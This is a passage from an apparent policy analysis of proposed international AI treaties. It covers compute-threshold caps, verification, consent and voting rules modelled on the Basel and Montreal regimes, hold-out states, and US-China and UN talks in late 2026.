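In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a narrow set of binding duties instead of a general cap. The duties would apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and showed abilities well beyond earlier models. They would cover loss of control and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and governments could regulate everything else as they liked. Stauffacher compares this to bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis,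 when states agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system but left the rest of banking to national regulators.

Supporters see identical rules as an advantage in negotiations between rivals. American, Chinese and European models, including open-weight ones, would all face the same duties. GCSP reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework already use a threshold near 10²⁶ operations, so negotiators would have a common starting point.

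The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues more generally that common rules are needed because no country can escape cross-border AI risks or contain them with its own regulations. Its contributors, most of them from Chinese institutions and companies, want the United Nations at the centre of the system.

#### How common limits deal with origin, harm and consent

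If a treaty set the same limit on training for every state, nobody would have to identify a state of origin before a disaster. The limit would apply whether the harm might fall on people, the high seas or an orbit. States would consent once, on joining, instead of replying to a notice for every project. State A could then authorize any training within the limit without asking other states, but could not authorize training above it.

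The drafters would have to apply the cap to the whole model rather than to the training done in each country. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and a developer splits a training run equally between three countries, with 4 × 10²⁵ operations in each. Each government would see a run well below the cap, but training the model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20% over the cap. The three governments would have to share their records to detect this.

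Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. As Finke points out, better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a cap. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, then after five years a developer at the cap could produce a model that would take 32 times that much computing power today. Stauffacher therefore proposes that a UN scientific panel regularly review the threshold. A limit on dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but nobody has found a definition that developers could not get around.

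#### When the limits would end

Many supporters of limits want them to be temporary, so Finke looked at how eight earlier arms control and environmental regimes handled their own termination. None set criteria for deciding that a treaty had achieved its purpose and could lapse. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

Finke's suggested agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives them a deadline, but a state that disliked the cap could refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to end.

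#### A precedent at sea

The London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on dumping at sea, shows both the promise and the weakness of regulating a technology early. In October 2013 its parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, or altering the ocean to counteract climate change. The amendment would ban ocean fertilisation, which adds nutrients such as iron so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. A state could issue a permit only for legitimate scientific research. The parties could later extend the amendment to other techniques.

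This rule would protect the high seas without requiring anyone to identify a victim, and states agreed on it before an industry had developed. But the amendment will not bind any state, including those that have accepted it, until two thirds of the parties accept it. Ten years after its adoption, only six of the more than fifty parties had accepted it, and it does not appear to have come into force since.

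In the meantime, states have relied mainly on non-binding resolutions. In a 2008 resolution, they agreed that they should not allow ocean fertilisation except for research. In 2012 a company nevertheless spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off Canada. An AI treaty with a similar two-thirds requirement could take years to enter into force, so its drafters would do better to let it bind the first few states as soon as they join.

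#### Could anyone check compliance?

The main practical objection to common limits is that compliance is hard to verify. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too. In Finke's pessimistic scenario, the signatories have no technical means of stopping each other, and comply mainly to protect their reputations. In a more hopeful one, they jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI data centres, and any of them can halt work by withholding its key.

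Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology for measuring computing use worldwide is not ready. Supporters can reply that a high threshold would leave few sites to inspect, and that large data centres are hard to hide. That is reasonable for now, but Stauffacher warns that armed forces have begun to use commercial data centres and that capable models increasingly run on smaller machines. Inspectors would find both much harder to check.

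### Who would have to agree?

A council that judged individual projects would need a rule for deciding them, and earlier treaties suggest two possibilities.

#### Prior consent in the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention of 1989 regulates international shipments of hazardous waste. The exporting state must notify the importing state and may not let the shipment leave until the importing state consents in writing. A state the waste passes through must normally consent in writing too, but it can waive this requirement, and the shipment may then proceed if that state does not reply within 60 days.

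This gives an importing state a veto, unlike the duty to consult in Article 9. In practice, the system depended on honest labelling and on officials who could judge what they were accepting. Traders could describe broken electronics as second-hand goods, and poorer countries often lacked the means to check. In 1995 the parties decided that consent was not enough and adopted a ban on hazardous waste exports from richer to poorer countries, which did not come into force until December 2019.

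Prior consent works for waste because a shipment goes to a particular country, which can avoid most of the danger by refusing it. State D could refuse to let a foreign developer train a model in D's data centres, but D would be no safer if the developer trained the model in State A instead. To protect itself, D would need a veto over the work in A. If all 192 states had such a veto, even useful projects would rarely go ahead. Prior consent is therefore better suited to deciding whether a project or a model's weights can move into a particular country than to deciding whether anyone should build the model.

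#### Majority voting in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a voting rule that gives no single state a veto. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but a state that refuses to compromise knows that the others could outvote it.

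Decisions under an AI treaty could require separate majorities of the states that host frontier developers and of those that do not. This would keep the host states from imposing a risk on the others, and the others from closing down an industry they do not have.

The rule would work badly if only the United States and China counted as hosts, because a majority would require both, giving each a veto. If the group included ten states with large data centres, six could approve a decision, but the United States or China might then refuse to join. A treaty can give small states more influence only while powerful states still prefer joining to staying out.

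### What about states that stay outside?

Hold-outs are a problem for a framework convention as well as for common limits, since a protocol binds only the states that join it. According to Finke, 95 states have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could likewise attract many states and still leave the main sources of risk unregulated.

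#### Trade measures against non-parties

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for states to stay out of the treaty. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to non-parties too. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The parties could exempt a non-party from these measures if they accepted that it was keeping to the Protocol's limits.

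Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade measures probably helped, because a country that exported refrigerators or cars risked losing its best markets if it stayed out. But developing countries also received ten extra years to comply and money to switch to other chemicals, and industry found substitutes. Nobody can say how many states would have joined because of the trade measures alone.

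For AI, the parties could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the treaty. Villalobos and Maas suggest giving access to other countries' markets and some of AI's benefits only to countries that meet the treaty's standards. Such measures could work against a country that has to import its chips, but they would do much less to the United States, whose companies control most of the world's AI computing power, or to China, which makes chips of its own.

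The World Internet Conference report argues that existing technology controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate. Chinese institutions have an interest in making this argument because China is the main target of those controls. But such controls do risk causing resentment. An exception for outside countries that keep to the limits, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would make it clearer that the purpose was safety rather than commercial advantage.

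#### A right to leave

A signatory might also fear being held to the cap while a non-party overtook it. Finke therefore proposes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a non-party obtained enough chips and started building a data centre, the signatories could withdraw before it was finished.

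This may persuade cautious governments to join, but the same clause would let a state leave for bad reasons. North Korea used a similar clause in 2003 to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and many states still dispute the withdrawal. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, so the case for a right to leave weakens with each capable state that joins.

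#### Access in return for restraint

States without frontier AI may suspect that a treaty would mainly protect the leaders' advantage. Stauffacher notes that a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of the major international AI initiatives. He thinks they would reject binding limits unless they also gained access to the technology. To provide that access, rich countries would help them adapt open models, share regional computing centres and pay for models that anyone could use.

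This bargain is modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which combined restrictions on weapons with a promise to share peaceful technology. Many countries in the Global South think that the nuclear powers did not keep that promise, so Stauffacher wants real funding early on. His reply to the fear of domination is convincing on that point, but open models can also give dangerous abilities to attackers in any country. The plan is safe only if the models that states share stay below the level of ability that is dangerous, and a threshold based on computing power would not guarantee that as algorithms improved.

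The table compares the three options on the problems that the Articles handle badly.

| | Central body | Framework convention | Common limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear origin | Compares filings and adds up risks | Each state must control its part of a project | Same limit everywhere, if states count a split training run as one |
| Global commons | Can pass on warnings, but adds no duty | Needs a protocol that covers them | Restrict the activity wherever the harm would fall |
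| Consent | State of origin still decides | A council could decide on the riskiest systems | States consent once, when they join |
| States outside | Little reason to join | A core group starts, with market access as an incentive | Trade measures, and a right to leave if an outsider catches up |

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

#### The United States and China

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

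US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the next meeting was due alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November. The day before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

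These plans are much closer to the emergency warnings in Article 17 than to a cap. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rejected recent calls from the US technology sector to slow AI development. The channel could still be valuable, since these two states host nearly all frontier training. But it would connect only them, and the other 191 UN members would have no right to the warnings.

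#### The United Nations

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, where the UN Secretary-General named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as its priorities (杨, 2026, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*). Neither body can make binding rules. Stauffacher would use the Dialogue to negotiate his proposed treaty.

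Even support for these bodies has become contentious. In late November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia had proposed the text to support the panel and the Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. Some governments may have disliked the sponsor or the wording more than the idea of UN talks.

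The draft still won only 58% of the votes for or against. Under a two-thirds rule it would have needed 91 votes, 12 more than it received. The resolution welcoming the 2025 climate opinion had far wider support. Governments would have to accept far more under a universal treaty restricting AI than under the November text.

China is also building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which according to Mills started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. This is part of the division that Villalobos and Maas feared in 2024, although the United States has so far preferred direct talks with China to a rival treaty with its allies.

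For now, information exchange is the step governments are closest to taking, and a central body could develop from it. The United States and China could agree to copy their warnings of serious incidents to an international body, which would pass them on to every other state. This would not require a new treaty or limits on either country's developers.
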